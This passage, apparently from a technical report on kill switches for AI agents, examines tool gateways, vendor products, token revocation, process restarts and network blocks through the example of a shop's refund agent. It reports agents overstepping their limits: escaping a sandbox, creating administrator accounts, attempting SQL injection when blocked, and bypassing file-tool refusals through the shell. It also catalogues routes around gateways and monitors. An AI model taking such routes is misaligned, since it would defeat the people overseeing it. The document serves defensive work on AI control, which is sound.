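| One tool | create_refund, whichever agent calls it | Order look-ups and replies |
| One user | Calls on behalf of an employee whose account someone has hijacked | Agents working for everyone else |
| One class of action | Every tool that moves money | Tools that only read data |
| Everything | All calls | Only what bypasses the gateway |

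MuleSoft has ready-made policies for some of these. It says one defines which tools agents can see, and another controls access by attributes such as a user's tier or network address.

Suppose the shop finds that its agent has been refunding orders that arrived intact. The operator sets create_refund to "refuse" and leaves get_order, which looks up orders, on "allow". When the next customer writes about a cracked teapot, the gateway lets the agent look up the order but refuses its call to create_refund. Stripe never receives a request, and the orchestrator hands the model an error instead of a refund record. The agent can still reply that a member of staff will handle the refund.

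A gateway stop works only as well as its rule matches the actions that cause harm. If an operator blocks the refund tool but the agent can also issue store credit, the operator has to block that tool too, or block every tool that moves money, which requires someone to have labelled those tools in advance. If the agent has one general tool that can send any request to Stripe, a rule about tool names can't separate refunds from look-ups, so the gateway has to inspect the arguments.

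Limits on amounts have a similar gap. A $50 limit per call would still let an agent that can issue partial refunds pay out $300 in six calls. The gateway would need to keep a running total of refunds for each payment.

### What MuleSoft, JetStream and CrowdStrike sell

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch acts at the model gateway. According to its launch announcement, it can stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or a whole tenant (one organisation's share of a system). MuleSoft claims that retries and alternate proxy paths are "completely inert" after a quarantine.

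The company's set-up guide supports a narrower claim. The feature works only on gateways customers run themselves, and administrators must apply the policy to each model proxy they want to protect. An agent keeps access to any proxy they forget. The guide covers quarantining an agent but not stopping a single request or session.

MuleSoft also announced that one "Restore" returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, but in the guide, the button restores access to the model. If the orchestrator ended the run when its model calls failed, somebody may still have to restart it, and refunds that went out before the freeze remain paid.

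A person has to order the quarantine after reviewing an alert. By default the software waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same kind of problem with the same agent. An agent that sends a $40 refund every 4 seconds would pay out $36,000 in that hour if nobody saw the first alert.

JetStream Security's kill switch covers both models and tools. According to *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026), each agent gets its own revocable key in place of the model provider's real one, and every call to a model or a Model Context Protocol server needs a valid entitlement. An administrator who disables an agent revokes its entitlement, and the agent's next request fails. JetStream justifies the design by saying that companies usually run several agents on one shared key, so they can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. The same control can disable many agents or the entire platform.

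According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream presented the Hugging Face attack as a reason to buy its kill switch. A switch like this could have helped OpenAI if all its agents' calls had gone through it. It could not have helped Hugging Face, because an attacker's model calls don't pass through the victim's gateway.

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to its press release, the power to terminate a running agent arrives "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the laptop, server or other machine on which the agent runs. The part that would end the agent's process was therefore not yet available.

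"The Gateway" almost certainly means the AI gateway in Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's platform for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, introduces that gateway and then defines the kill switch as cutting off access to "designated AI models and providers" through it. *CrowdStrike extends Falcon AI Detection across key gateways* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in June that CrowdStrike had also linked its detection software to gateways from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, JetStream and others. CrowdStrike doesn't mention those gateways when it describes the switch.

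On 1 September CrowdStrike (2026) called its gateway "pre-beta" and planned a general release for the last quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) reported that the company's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said that week that CrowdStrike had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect. menow.fr's *CrowdStrike ajoute un bouton d’arrêt pour les agents IA* reported that two months later the company announced the general release of the gateway alongside the switch.

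After the launch, the product page still listed the ability to stop agents by type at the gateway as "coming soon". If the shop's refund agent and marketing agent use the same model, blocking that model stops both. In September, CrowdStrike had argued that the endpoint is the critical control point, because agents act through the operating system on files, credentials and networks. A model gateway can't block those actions directly, so the first version of the switch didn't cover the endpoint.

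| Product | What a stop blocks | Smallest target in the maker's product documents | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuleSoft | Model calls, at each proxy with the policy | One agent | Only on gateways that customers run themselves |
| JetStream | Model calls and Model Context Protocol calls | One agent | Takes effect at the agent's next request |
| CrowdStrike | Access to chosen models and providers | One model or provider | Stops by agent type and on the endpoint still planned |

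There seems to be no public independent test of any of these switches. menow.fr points out that CrowdStrike's launch of its product doesn't show that it works, and the same applies to the other vendors. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes one maker's claim that its "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but concludes that it won't be easy to build an off switch that AI can't defeat.

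The experiments on AgentWarden and Progent show that a proxy can refuse calls reliably, but they didn't include these products. A useful test would record the time from the click to the last change at Stripe while the agent retries, holds a batch of pending calls and has a second route. MuleSoft recommends that customers try a stop and a restore on a non-production agent before they need one. The shop could do this on a test account in an afternoon.

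### Routes around the gateway

Every path to the tool has to pass through the gateway, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. The refund agent could break it in several ordinary ways:

- It sends the refund from a command line, with a Stripe key that it found in a file.
- The developers gave the orchestrator its own Stripe key for testing and never removed it.
- The shop's help-desk software has its own connection to Stripe, and the agent can press the refund button there.
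- The agent controls a browser in which an employee has logged in to Stripe's dashboard.

In each case the operator's rule remains in force, and the gateway's log shows no refunds at all.

EmpowerID's *Runtime Execution Control Has Two Layers. Most Vendors Only Sell You One* (2026) also argues that an agent can bypass checks inside its own software if its runtime holds credentials or can call services directly. EmpowerID recommends enforcement at the boundary, which it says withstands even the theft of credentials because "the agent never holds the key". The company sells that kind of enforcement. Its reasoning is right, but it doesn't cover the help-desk software or the open browser, where the agent uses access that belongs to something else.

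A gateway in a developer's own systems can't stop a thief who has the real provider key, because the thief can call the provider directly. JetStream cites a developer whose stolen key for Google's Gemini models ran up $82,314 in charges in about 48 hours as an example of spending that its customers could stop. Its product would help only if the thief had stolen one of its revocable keys instead, so the switch depends on keeping the real key out of reach.

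An identity system can leave a similar gap. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, has a kill switch that stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. A token the agent already holds stays valid until it expires or an administrator revokes it. A gateway that checks only the token's signature and expiry date would keep accepting it, whereas one that also checks every request against a list of blocked agents would refuse it at once.

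A blocked agent can also act through another agent. The refund agent might write "customer still owed $40" in a ticket, and a second agent that handles overdue tickets might read the note and issue the refund. The gateway would allow the call because it carries the second agent's identity. MuleSoft claims that no neighbouring agent will accept requests from a quarantined one, but a note in a shared ticket isn't a request between agents. Blocking create_refund for every agent would prevent this.

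The shell test for a stop flag also works here. An attempt to reach Stripe without going through the gateway should fail both because there is no key and because there is no network connection.

### What an agent does after a refusal

If the tool gateway refuses a call, the agent's loop continues and the model may try another approach. That is useful when a search tool is down, but it can defeat a block meant to keep money from leaving the account.

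TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes far worse reactions in recent incidents. While doing simple tasks such as collecting data about Canadian divorce records, agents that met an obstacle exploited unknown software flaws or tried SQL injection (inserting database commands through an input field). The article gives no rates, so it shows only that such reactions happen. A refund agent without a command line has far fewer ways to act like this.

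The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. A vague error such as "service unavailable" can prompt the agent to retry; an agent in the Hugging Face attack mistook its loss of access for an overload. "The shop has switched off refunds. Do not retry. Tell the customer that staff will reply" gives the model a way to finish the task. But this message works at the prompt layer, so the software must keep refusing refunds even if the model ignores it.

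Holding a call can create duplicate requests. Suppose the gateway holds the kettle refund for approval, and the orchestrator times out after a minute each time the agent asks for it. If the agent keeps asking, after an hour the approval list contains 60 requests for the same $40, and an employee who approves them all in one click may send $2,400 if the original payment was large enough. The shop can prevent this by having the gateway recognise repeated requests and reuse one idempotency key, so that Stripe treats them as a single operation.

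Blocking refunds also doesn't stop an agent that can still send email from telling customers that their money is on the way. The operator should read a sample of its replies after the block, or block outgoing messages too.

When a model gateway refuses a call, the orchestrator's error handling determines what happens next, because no model is there to react. The orchestrator may retry, end the run, or switch to a backup model from another provider. Developers add backups to keep work going during an outage, and a kill switch looks like an outage to the orchestrator. If the backup connection bypasses the gateway, the agent keeps running on the backup model.

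A gateway could also count refusals. After, say, five refused refunds in a minute, it could cut off the agent's model access and alert a person. Some products already act automatically. TechRadar reports that Trust3 AI's switch can trigger when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Automatic stops save time when nobody is watching, but a false alarm would stop an agent that is working properly.

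### Calls that Stripe has already accepted

A block does not stop a call that the gateway has already forwarded, and a single call can do a lot of work. If the shop built a tool that refunds a list of orders, the gateway would check the call once, and the tool could then issue 200 refunds, or $8,000, after the operator had blocked the agent. To prevent this, the developers could make the tool check for a block before each refund, or the shop could offer only a tool that makes one refund per call, so that the gateway checks each one.

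After a stop, the gateway's log is the best place to start the cleanup. If it records the calls themselves, the shop can list the refunds that the gateway allowed in the last few minutes and compare them with Stripe's records. MuleSoft advertises a tamper-evident record of each intervention, with every entry tied to the one before it, and JetStream records who disabled an agent and when. Those records would help an auditor find out who pressed the switch, but they can't show which customers received refunds.

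### When the gateway itself fails

If a gateway handles every call, an outage can interrupt every agent. A gateway with 99.9% uptime is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it holds the only Stripe key, it fails closed during those minutes, because nothing else can make the payment. Refunds and order look-ups both wait until the gateway is back up.

Two gateways would cut the expected downtime to under 3 seconds a month if they failed independently, but an administrator can break both by sending them the same faulty policy. Both also need an up-to-date list of blocked agents, or the refund agent can get through whenever its traffic goes to the one with an outdated list.

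Neither MuleSoft's guide nor JetStream's paper explains what happens to calls when the gateway can't reach the service that decides whether to allow them. A buyer should ask, then disconnect that service during a trial to see whether refunds still go through.

As with a stop flag, the shop can refuse only refunds during such an outage and let order look-ups continue under the last known policy.

After a bad outage, engineers will be tempted to add an emergency route that connects the orchestrator directly to Stripe. If they leave it in place, the next refund agent will be able to bypass the block and reach Stripe with a working key.

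## Stops in the infrastructure: processes, credentials and networks

An agent that gets around the gateway still needs a running process, a working credential, a network connection and a model to call. An operator can remove any of these without relying on the model or the orchestrator's code. But cluster software can restart a process, a revoked token can keep working for most of an hour, and a new firewall rule may leave existing connections open.

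### Ending the process and keeping it ended

Many companies run their programs on Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together. Suppose the shop runs each refund agent in its own pod, and the operator deletes one of the pods.

Kubernetes first sends the processes a signal to exit. According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, the default grace period is 30 seconds. If a container is still running after that, the software on its machine sends SIGKILL, which a process can't ignore. A well-written orchestrator can use the 30 seconds to finish the current refund and record it. An orchestrator that ignores the first signal could start eight more refunds, worth $320, at a rate of one $40 refund every 4 seconds. The operator can avoid this by setting a shorter grace period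 in the delete command.

Ending the whole container also ends any background scripts the agent started inside it, which OpenClaw's "/stop" command leaves running. But Kubernetes may then start a new agent. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* explains that a ReplicaSet keeps a set number of identical pods running, and that a higher-level component, the Deployment, usually manages it. If the operator deletes the pod, the ReplicaSet creates another, and if she deletes the ReplicaSet, the Deployment creates a new one, which then creates new pods. To stop the agent, she has to delete the Deployment or set its number of pods to zero.

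Other software that keeps programs running does the same thing:

| What keeps the agent running | After someone only kills the process | A stop that lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kubernetes Deployment | The container restarts in the same pod | Set the Deployment to zero pods |
| Linux service manager (systemd) with automatic restart | A new process starts, usually within a second | Stop the service and disable it, so that it doesn't return at the next boot |
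| Docker container with the restart policy "always" | The container restarts | Stop the container and change the policy, or it returns when Docker itself restarts |
| A schedule | The next run starts on time | Suspend the schedule |

Even setting the number of pods to zero may not last. Some teams use deployment tools that keep a cluster's settings the same as those in a code repository, and such a tool may set the number back to three. Those teams have to change the number in the repository for it to stay at zero.

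Kubernetes also offers a forced deletion that skips the grace period and removes the pod's record without waiting for the machine to confirm that the processes have ended. If that machine has lost its connection to the rest of the cluster, the agent may keep issuing refunds after the pod has disappeared from the operator's screen.

### Jobs that other services already hold

Killing an agent's process doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to another program. Suppose the refund agent puts refund requests on a message queue instead of calling Stripe itself, and a separate payment program takes one request at a time from the queue. The agent adds 90 requests within a few seconds, the payment program pays one every 10 seconds, and the operator kills the agent after two minutes. By then, 12 refunds have gone out. The remaining 78, worth $3,120, will follow over the next 13 minutes because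 the payment program is still running and has its own credentials.

To stop payments the agent has already queued, the operator has to pause the payment program or clear the queue. The operator also has to stop emails waiting at a mail provider, a software release that the agent approved before it was shut down, and refunds that Stripe keeps pending until the shop's balance covers them.

A queue can also bring back work that the kill interrupted. Queues commonly keep a job until the program that took it confirms that it has finished. On Amazon's queue service, an unconfirmed job becomes available again after 30 seconds by default. If an agent is killed halfway through a job from a queue, another copy of the agent can then pick up the same job.

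An agent with wide permissions can leave behind more than running jobs. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's responders had to remove administrator accounts an agent had set up. A cleanup therefore has to list both what the agent created and what it was running.

### Revoking credentials

Stripe checks its API keys on every request, so an expired key stops working quickly. Many other services use OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. The agent sends an access token with each request, and this token usually lasts for minutes or hours. When it expires, the agent gets a new one by sending a longer-lived refresh token to the authorization server, which issues the tokens.

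Access tokens are often self-contained, meaning they carry the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature. A service that receives a token can check the signature by itself, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But because it doesn't contact the issuer, the service can't learn that the token has been revoked unless the developers add a way for it to find out.

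Suppose the shop has its own refund service, which accepts self-contained tokens and passes valid requests to Stripe:

- At minute 0 the agent gets an access token that lasts 60 minutes.
- At minute 10 an administrator sees a run of bad refunds and revokes the agent's access.
- At minute 11 the agent requests another refund. The signature is valid and the token hasn't expired, so the service pays.
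- At minute 60 the token expires. The agent tries to renew it, and the issuer refuses.

The token worked for 50 minutes after the administrator revoked it. At one $40 refund every 4 seconds, that is 750 refunds, or $30,000. The gap can be a few minutes longer, because the standard for these tokens lets services allow for clocks that disagree.

OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets programs ask the authorization server to cancel a token. It requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Services that check tokens themselves need a further measure, and the standard lists short-lived access tokens as one option. A companion standard, RFC 7662, lets a service ask the issuer whether a token is still active. Services often cache the answer to save time, so a canceled token can still work for a short while.

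| How the refund service handles tokens | Longest time a token works after revocation at minute 10 | Refunds in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60-minute tokens, no check with the issuer | 50 minutes | 750 ($30,000) |
| 60-minute tokens, told of revocations within 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 225 ($9,000) |
| 5-minute tokens, no check with the issuer | 5 minutes | 75 ($3,000) |
| 60-minute tokens, checks with the issuer and stores the answer for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 15 ($600) |

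Microsoft's continuous access evaluation notifies participating services, such as its email service, when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Microsoft aims for this to take effect almost immediately but documents delays of up to 15 minutes while the notice spreads. Because services can cut off access early, Microsoft lets access tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary ones. The feature began with people's accounts, and support for software accounts has been narrower, so a company can't assume that it covers an agent.

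Programs on Amazon Web Services often work under a role, a set of permissions that they take on for a session of up to 12 hours. An administrator can't recall a session's credentials, but the "revoke sessions" button attaches a rule to the role that denies every request from sessions that began before a cut-off time. Amazon sets the cut-off about 30 seconds into the future, to allow for the time the rule takes to reach all its regions. Sessions that begin later still work, so the administrator also has to remove the refund agent's right to use the role. Otherwise, the agent can start a new session a minute after the revocation and carry on.

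On Google Cloud, removing a permission from an account usually takes effect within about two minutes, but Google warns that it can take seven or more. Deleting an account's key doesn't cancel the short-lived tokens a program has already obtained with it. To cancel those, the administrator has to disable the account.

These stops are much easier if each agent has its own identity. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends that companies list all their agents and divide them into small groups. Each agent then gets an identity whose access the company can limit or revoke through its cloud platform's existing controls.

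### Blocking the network

A network can block an agent from listed addresses and allow all others, or allow only listed addresses. The second approach is called deny by default, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends it where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It suits a kill switch well because the operator doesn't have to guess where the agent might connect. If the refund agent may reach only Stripe and the model, she can cut off its access by deleting two entries.

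OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, uses a proxy that intercepts every outbound connection and passes the destination, port and calling program to a policy engine (NVIDIA, 2026). The proxy blocks the connection unless a rule matches all three. According to NVIDIA, the only built-in exception is an internal address for reaching the model.

Checking the calling program blocks one way around the gateway. If the agent finds a Stripe key in a file and tries to send a refund with curl, a common command-line tool, the refund fails because the rule allows the shop's payment program to reach Stripe but doesn't list curl. The protection is weaker if the payment program is a Python script and the rule lists Python itself, because the rule then also allows a Python script the agent writes.

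NVIDIA's descriptions differ on where the check on outbound requests runs. Its March account puts the proxy inside the sandbox. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor, which checks these requests, as running completely separate from the sandbox. A separate check is better for a kill switch because the agent's own commands are less likely to reach it.

The supervisor can also do a tool gateway's job. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains that for some kinds of traffic it can allow a read and block a write through the same service, and that it holds the real credentials, adding them only to requests that have passed its checks. (OpenShell also has a component named Gateway, but that one manages sandboxes and their policies.)

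A new block may not cut connections that are already open. In Kubernetes, whether a changed network rule ends an existing connection depends on the cluster's networking software. On Amazon's virtual servers, removing a firewall rule often leaves established connections working until they close. Programs that call the same service repeatedly tend to keep a connection open and reuse it, so the refund agent could keep sending refunds through the connection it opened before the block. The operator also has to close the open connections or restart the proxy they run through.

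The list of allowed addresses also needs care, because an agent that is allowed to reach only a shared code-hosting site can still publish a password there. The network barrier itself can also have a flaw, as when agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July.

### Removing the right to write to a database

Revoking an agent's write permission is the closest software equivalent to the freeze that Jason Lemkin typed into Replit's chat. In most business databases, each program logs in under an account, and the administrator can withdraw that account's right to add, change or delete rows while still letting it read them. If the model then returns a command to delete a table's contents, the database rejects it with an error, whatever the conversation contains.

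Withdrawing an account's permissions is less effective if the account owns the tables. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a table's owner can always change its structure or delete it, and an administrator can't withdraw that right without changing the owner. An owner can also restore its own ordinary write permissions. Lemkin's agent ran a kind of script that usually changes the structure of tables. If the agent's account owned the tables, as is common when a single account sets up and runs an app, withdrawing its row permissions would not have stopped the script.

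The shop can prevent this with two accounts. One owns the tables, and staff use it only for changes they have approved. The agent uses the other, which has permission to write rows until a freeze withdraws that permission. Replit went further after the incident and gave its agent only a read-only copy of live data.

PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes new transactions read-only by default. It helps prevent accidental writes, but the connected program can turn it off with one SQL statement, so it restrains an agent only as long as the model doesn't output that statement.

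Databases also differ in when a permission change takes effect. PostgreSQL checks permissions for each new command, though a command that has already started can finish. In MySQL, a change to permissions on a single table applies from the program's next request, but a change to server-wide permissions doesn't affect programs that are already connected. The administrator therefore also has to end the connection of an agent with server-wide rights, which makes the database undo any transaction the agent hadn't completed.

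### Cutting the link to the model

A company that runs its own copy of a model can turn off the server, and every agent that relies on it stops getting replies, including agents nobody knew about. However, someone can start another copy from the same files, and a company can overlook one version of a model, as OpenAI did in July.

Most businesses use a vendor's model over the internet and can't switch it off. A business can end its own access by expiring its key and blocking the vendor's address, but the vendor will still serve everyone else. If an attacker's agent is using the same model to attack the business, only the vendor or the attacker can cut off that agent's access to the model. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch would be "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet.

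Some vendors also run the agent's loop, as Anthropic does in its hosting service, so the customer has to stop the agent by ending its session through the vendor.

IT Brew also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT may stop a model that is part of a business product. A vendor that suspends a model also stops customers' agents that were behaving well. A customer who wants the vendor to provide an emergency stop should find out in advance whom to call and how long the process takes.

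### NVIDIA Sentry

All of these stops depend on software that an agent might reach if it took over the machine. NVIDIA's Sentry, announced on 28 September 2026 as part of a platform that also includes OpenShell, addresses this by running the controls on a different processor.

Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles the server's network traffic. It is separate from the server's main processor, where the agent runs. In NVIDIA's design, the BlueField sits on the server's only path to the model, so an agent that escapes its sandbox and gains full control of the main processor still has to send its traffic through hardware it doesn't control.

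NVIDIA (2026) describes two main parts of Sentry. DOCA Tower is a proxy that inspects traffic in both directions between the agent and the outside world. It decrypts the agent's requests and checks them against rules the operator has written. DOCA Argus monitors the agent's environment. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it reads selected parts of the server's memory directly from the BlueField and raises alerts when its rules match, without needing any software on the server. An agent therefore can't disable it by killing a monitoring program. Sentry combines the two, so it can take into account whether a request comes from an approved, unaltered container.

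Specialised AI models can also classify the agent's messages to detect changes in its behaviour. They can run inline, while the request waits, or out of band, on a copy of the traffic. An inline check can block the first bad request but delays every request. An out-of-band check adds no delay but may detect the first bad request only after it has gone through.

NVIDIA's central claim is that if an agent tries to move outside its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". When Sentry launched, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details of what this means. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* later described the response as blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication. If that is all Sentry does, the process keeps running on the main processor without being able to communicate, and the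 operator still has to end it and keep it from restarting.

The milliseconds are also counted only from when Sentry detects a violation. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $40 for a kettle that arrived intact. The request comes from the right container, goes to Stripe and stays under the limit, so it crosses no boundary and Sentry may have nothing to detect. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that companies deploying agents must write the rules themselves, and that the platform won't prevent models from being deceitful or making mistakes. Hardwareluxx likewise leaves open whether Sentry will reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour.

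Sentry is best suited to cases like the one in July, where agents broke out of a sandbox and took over internal machines. It would have given OpenAI a control that those agents couldn't reach by gaining administrator rights on a server. NVIDIA's announcements contain no test results that indicate whether it would have detected the agents sooner.

Few companies could use Sentry quickly. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that it requires supported hardware, and HotHardware wrote at the launch that only NVIDIA's own servers offered it. On 21 October NVIDIA announced a wider design built around Sentry and OpenShell and described it as available. NVIDIA also said that a link with the business-software company ServiceNow lets customers revoke an agent's access "across software and hardware within seconds", but the announcement's closing notes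 say that many of the products and features "remain in various stages". A company that rents ordinary cloud servers can use OpenShell today, since it is open source and runs on other makers' processors.

### Healthy agents, half-finished work and lost evidence

A broader stop shuts down more systems that were working properly. If the shop turns off a model server that also sorts customer emails and screens orders for fraud, the fraud check stops too, and the checkout has to accept orders unscreened or refuse them. Disabling a database account that the agent shares with the checkout causes the same trouble as revoking a shared Stripe key. An operator who knows this may hesitate, and the agent issues 15 more refunds for each minute of delay. Separate accounts, keys and containers make a stop less disruptive, so people are more likely to use it early.

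A sudden stop can also leave inconsistent records. The refund agent asks Stripe for the refund and then marks the order as refunded in the shop's database. If the operator kills it between these steps, the customer gets her money but the order still shows a refund owed, and the next agent or employee handling open orders may pay her again. A database can undo its own unfinished changes when a program is killed, but it can't undo a refund made through Stripe.

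The process's memory also holds evidence, including the current context, the model's last reply and any calls the process was about to make. When Kubernetes finishes deleting a pod, it also removes the pod's record, and logs stored only on that pod are usually lost. To find out why the agent refunded intact kettles, the shop needs logs that the agent's software sends elsewhere as it runs. Sentry keeps tamper-evident records on the BlueField for the same purpose.

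Operators can instead isolate the agent and leave it in place. In Kubernetes, they can change a pod's label so that its ReplicaSet no longer counts it. Engineers do this to take a faulty web server out of service and examine it. Relabeling alone is risky for an agent because, unlike a web server, an agent in a loop keeps working without incoming requests. Kubernetes also starts a replacement, so the shop now has two agents issuing refunds. The operator also has to set the Deployment to zero pods and block the isolated pod's network.

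An operator can also freeze the agent by using container software to suspend every process in its container. The agent then issues no more refunds, and its memory stays intact, so investigators can still read what it was doing. Freezing doesn't cancel the agent's tokens or the jobs it has queued. In Kubernetes, an automatic health check may also restart the container because the frozen agent doesn't respond, which destroys the evidence and sets the agent running again. The operator should switch that check off before freezing the agent.

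## How the four layers compare and combine

Suspending a container works even when the model ignores its instructions and the orchestrator has a bug, because the software that suspends the container runs outside both. Security engineers made a general form of this argument half a century ago, and several recent papers apply it to agents.

### Checking every access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described the principle of complete mediation, which says a system should check every access to every object for authority, including during startup, fault recovery and shutdown. The system must also reliably identify who made each request, which it can't do when two agents share a token. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated when the authority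 changes. An orchestrator's cached stop flag has this problem, as does an access token that still works after an administrator has revoked it.

Engineers call a program that performs such checks a reference monitor. In 1972 the security researcher James Anderson set out three criteria for one, which are that nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and engineers can verify that it works. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies these criteria to AI agents and concludes that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. Text in the context doesn't sit between the model's output and the tools, compaction can delete it, and nobody can tell by inspecting it how a model will respond. A flag in the orchestrator does better because it sits between the model and the tools that the orchestrator runs, but it fails the tampering test if the agent's commands can edit it.

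### What access control, guardrails and approval each miss

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a paper subtitled *Policies on Paths*, start from the observation that harm often lies in a sequence of actions. Reading the customer database is harmless and so is sending an email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. They argue that prompt instructions can't enforce anything, and they find a gap in each of the other usual controls:

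- Access control does prevent actions, but usually without regard to what the agent did earlier. An agent that may read the database and send email has everything it needs for the leak.
- Built-in guardrails are checks in the agent's own code, so they run under the agent's authority. An agent that can write code could write some that goes around them.
- Content filters can spot a social security number in an email, but not that the agent opened a restricted file an hour before.
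- Human approval adds judgement, but a fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can read, and the violation may have happened before the first request appears.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy engine outside the agent that evaluates each action before it runs. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it proposes and Σ a set of facts shared across the organisation, such as which agents have read which data. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action violates the policy. The engine combines the results of all its policies into one score:

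v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, steers the agent (by adding a hint to its context or asking a person), or blocks the action and ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that low scores can add up under this formula. If twenty policies each return 3%, the combined score is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, and the engine may block an action that scored low on every policy. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may react to the same feature of an action.

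An agent's history helps the engine decide whether to stop it, but matters much less once someone has made that decision. In this framework, a kill switch would be one policy that returns 1 for every agent on a stop list, whatever the agent did before. Ordinary access control can do that. It ignores context, so it detects leaks poorly, but it can still keep an agent blocked.

The paper defines its terms precisely, and some of its conclusions follow from the definitions alone. Access control, for example, is a policy function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The rest is a proposal without experiments, and two of the three authors, Kaptein and Khan, list an affiliation with Kyvvu, which is developing such a policy engine. The paper distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls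 the engine and could skip the call. Agents that use Kyvvu's engine call it before each step, so their compliance is enforced only if nothing in their code can skip the call. Kaptein and colleagues describe completeness as an architectural assumption, "not a proven invariant", because an agent that runs code might start processes that bypass the engine.

### Seven points at which to interrupt

A check on the tool call comes late in the agent's work. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes checking earlier as well. In this design, a "reasoning plane" makes every decision and four other planes carry the decisions out: network, identity, endpoint (the machines on which agents run) and data. The reasoning plane is a program that applies written policies, not the language model. The other four planes correspond roughly to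 the infrastructure layer.

Tallam defines stop-anywhere mediation as a system's ability to intervene at seven points in the agent's work. For the broken kettle, the points would be:

1. Plan formation: the model settles on looking up the order and refunding $40.
2. Context retrieval: the agent fetches the order and the refund policy.
3. Tool selection: it picks create_refund.
4. Argument generation: it fills in the payment number and the amount.
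5. Action commit: the request leaves for Stripe.
6. Output return: Stripe's record of the refund comes back.
7. Audit emission: the system seals its own record of what it decided.

Up to the fifth point, the system can block the refund without having to undo anything. After that it has to compensate, for instance by charging the customer again. At each point the system can let the agent go on or choose one of six interruptions:

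| Interruption | What it could mean for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Pause | Hold the run until a second check of its permissions finishes |
| Escalate | Ask a member of staff and wait for the answer |
| Narrow | Let the agent continue with order look-ups only |
| Modify | Change a $400 refund to $40 before the request goes out |
| Defer | Wait until the warehouse confirms the return, and decide again at a deadline |
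| Rollback | Return to an earlier checkpoint and reverse whatever can be reversed |

Tallam's six interruptions do not include ending a run permanently. Tallam treats an ordinary denial as a pause of unlimited length, which is enough for a single call. But a person or recovery software could resume a whole agent paused this way, so an operator would still need to end the run and prevent a restart. Tallam argues that the six interruptions cover every decision such a system needs, but says that this is not a formal proof.

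The same is true of the architecture's four "invariants", one of which is that the deciding program is present at every observable point. Tallam argues for them from the structure of the design and leaves formal verification to others. The measurements cover only the core of the policy engine, with a simulated agent and simulated planes, so they don't test whether the system can stop a live agent. In 5,000 random chains in which one agent delegated work to another, the engine computed the right permissions every time and rejected every attempt to pass on a permission that the delegating agent lacked. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average.

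The design also depends on which points the orchestrator exposes. According to Tallam, every orchestrator exposes the action commit, because it coincides with the tool call, but few expose plan formation. Where only the action commit is available, the system covers one of the seven points and works much like an ordinary tool gateway. To keep decisions fast, Tallam wants the deciding program to run in the agent's own process or in a companion process. In the agent's process, it would resemble the built-in guardrails that Kaptein and colleagues criticise, and an agent that can run commands there might reach it. Tallam concedes that an attacker who took over the reasoning plane would control every decision.

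### Routes that nobody checks

The case for an outside control holds only if everything the agent does must pass through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this condition strict by defining "the agent" as the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts. A background script that keeps running after the agent loop ends is therefore part of the agent. Mediation is complete only if none of these parts can act without going through the control.

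Li and colleagues tested such boundaries in three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write to a file, the same write went through on the command line, because the check applied only to that tool. Stopping a background task could also leave its process running after the agent had reported that the task was stopped. The task's ID referred to a wrapper program around the real process, and ending the wrapper didn't always end the process. The experiments show that these boundaries can fail, but don't measure how often they do.

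Even a system's developer can miscount its paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents whose developer first claimed that its checks covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A later count of the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them covered, and the developer withdrew the claim.

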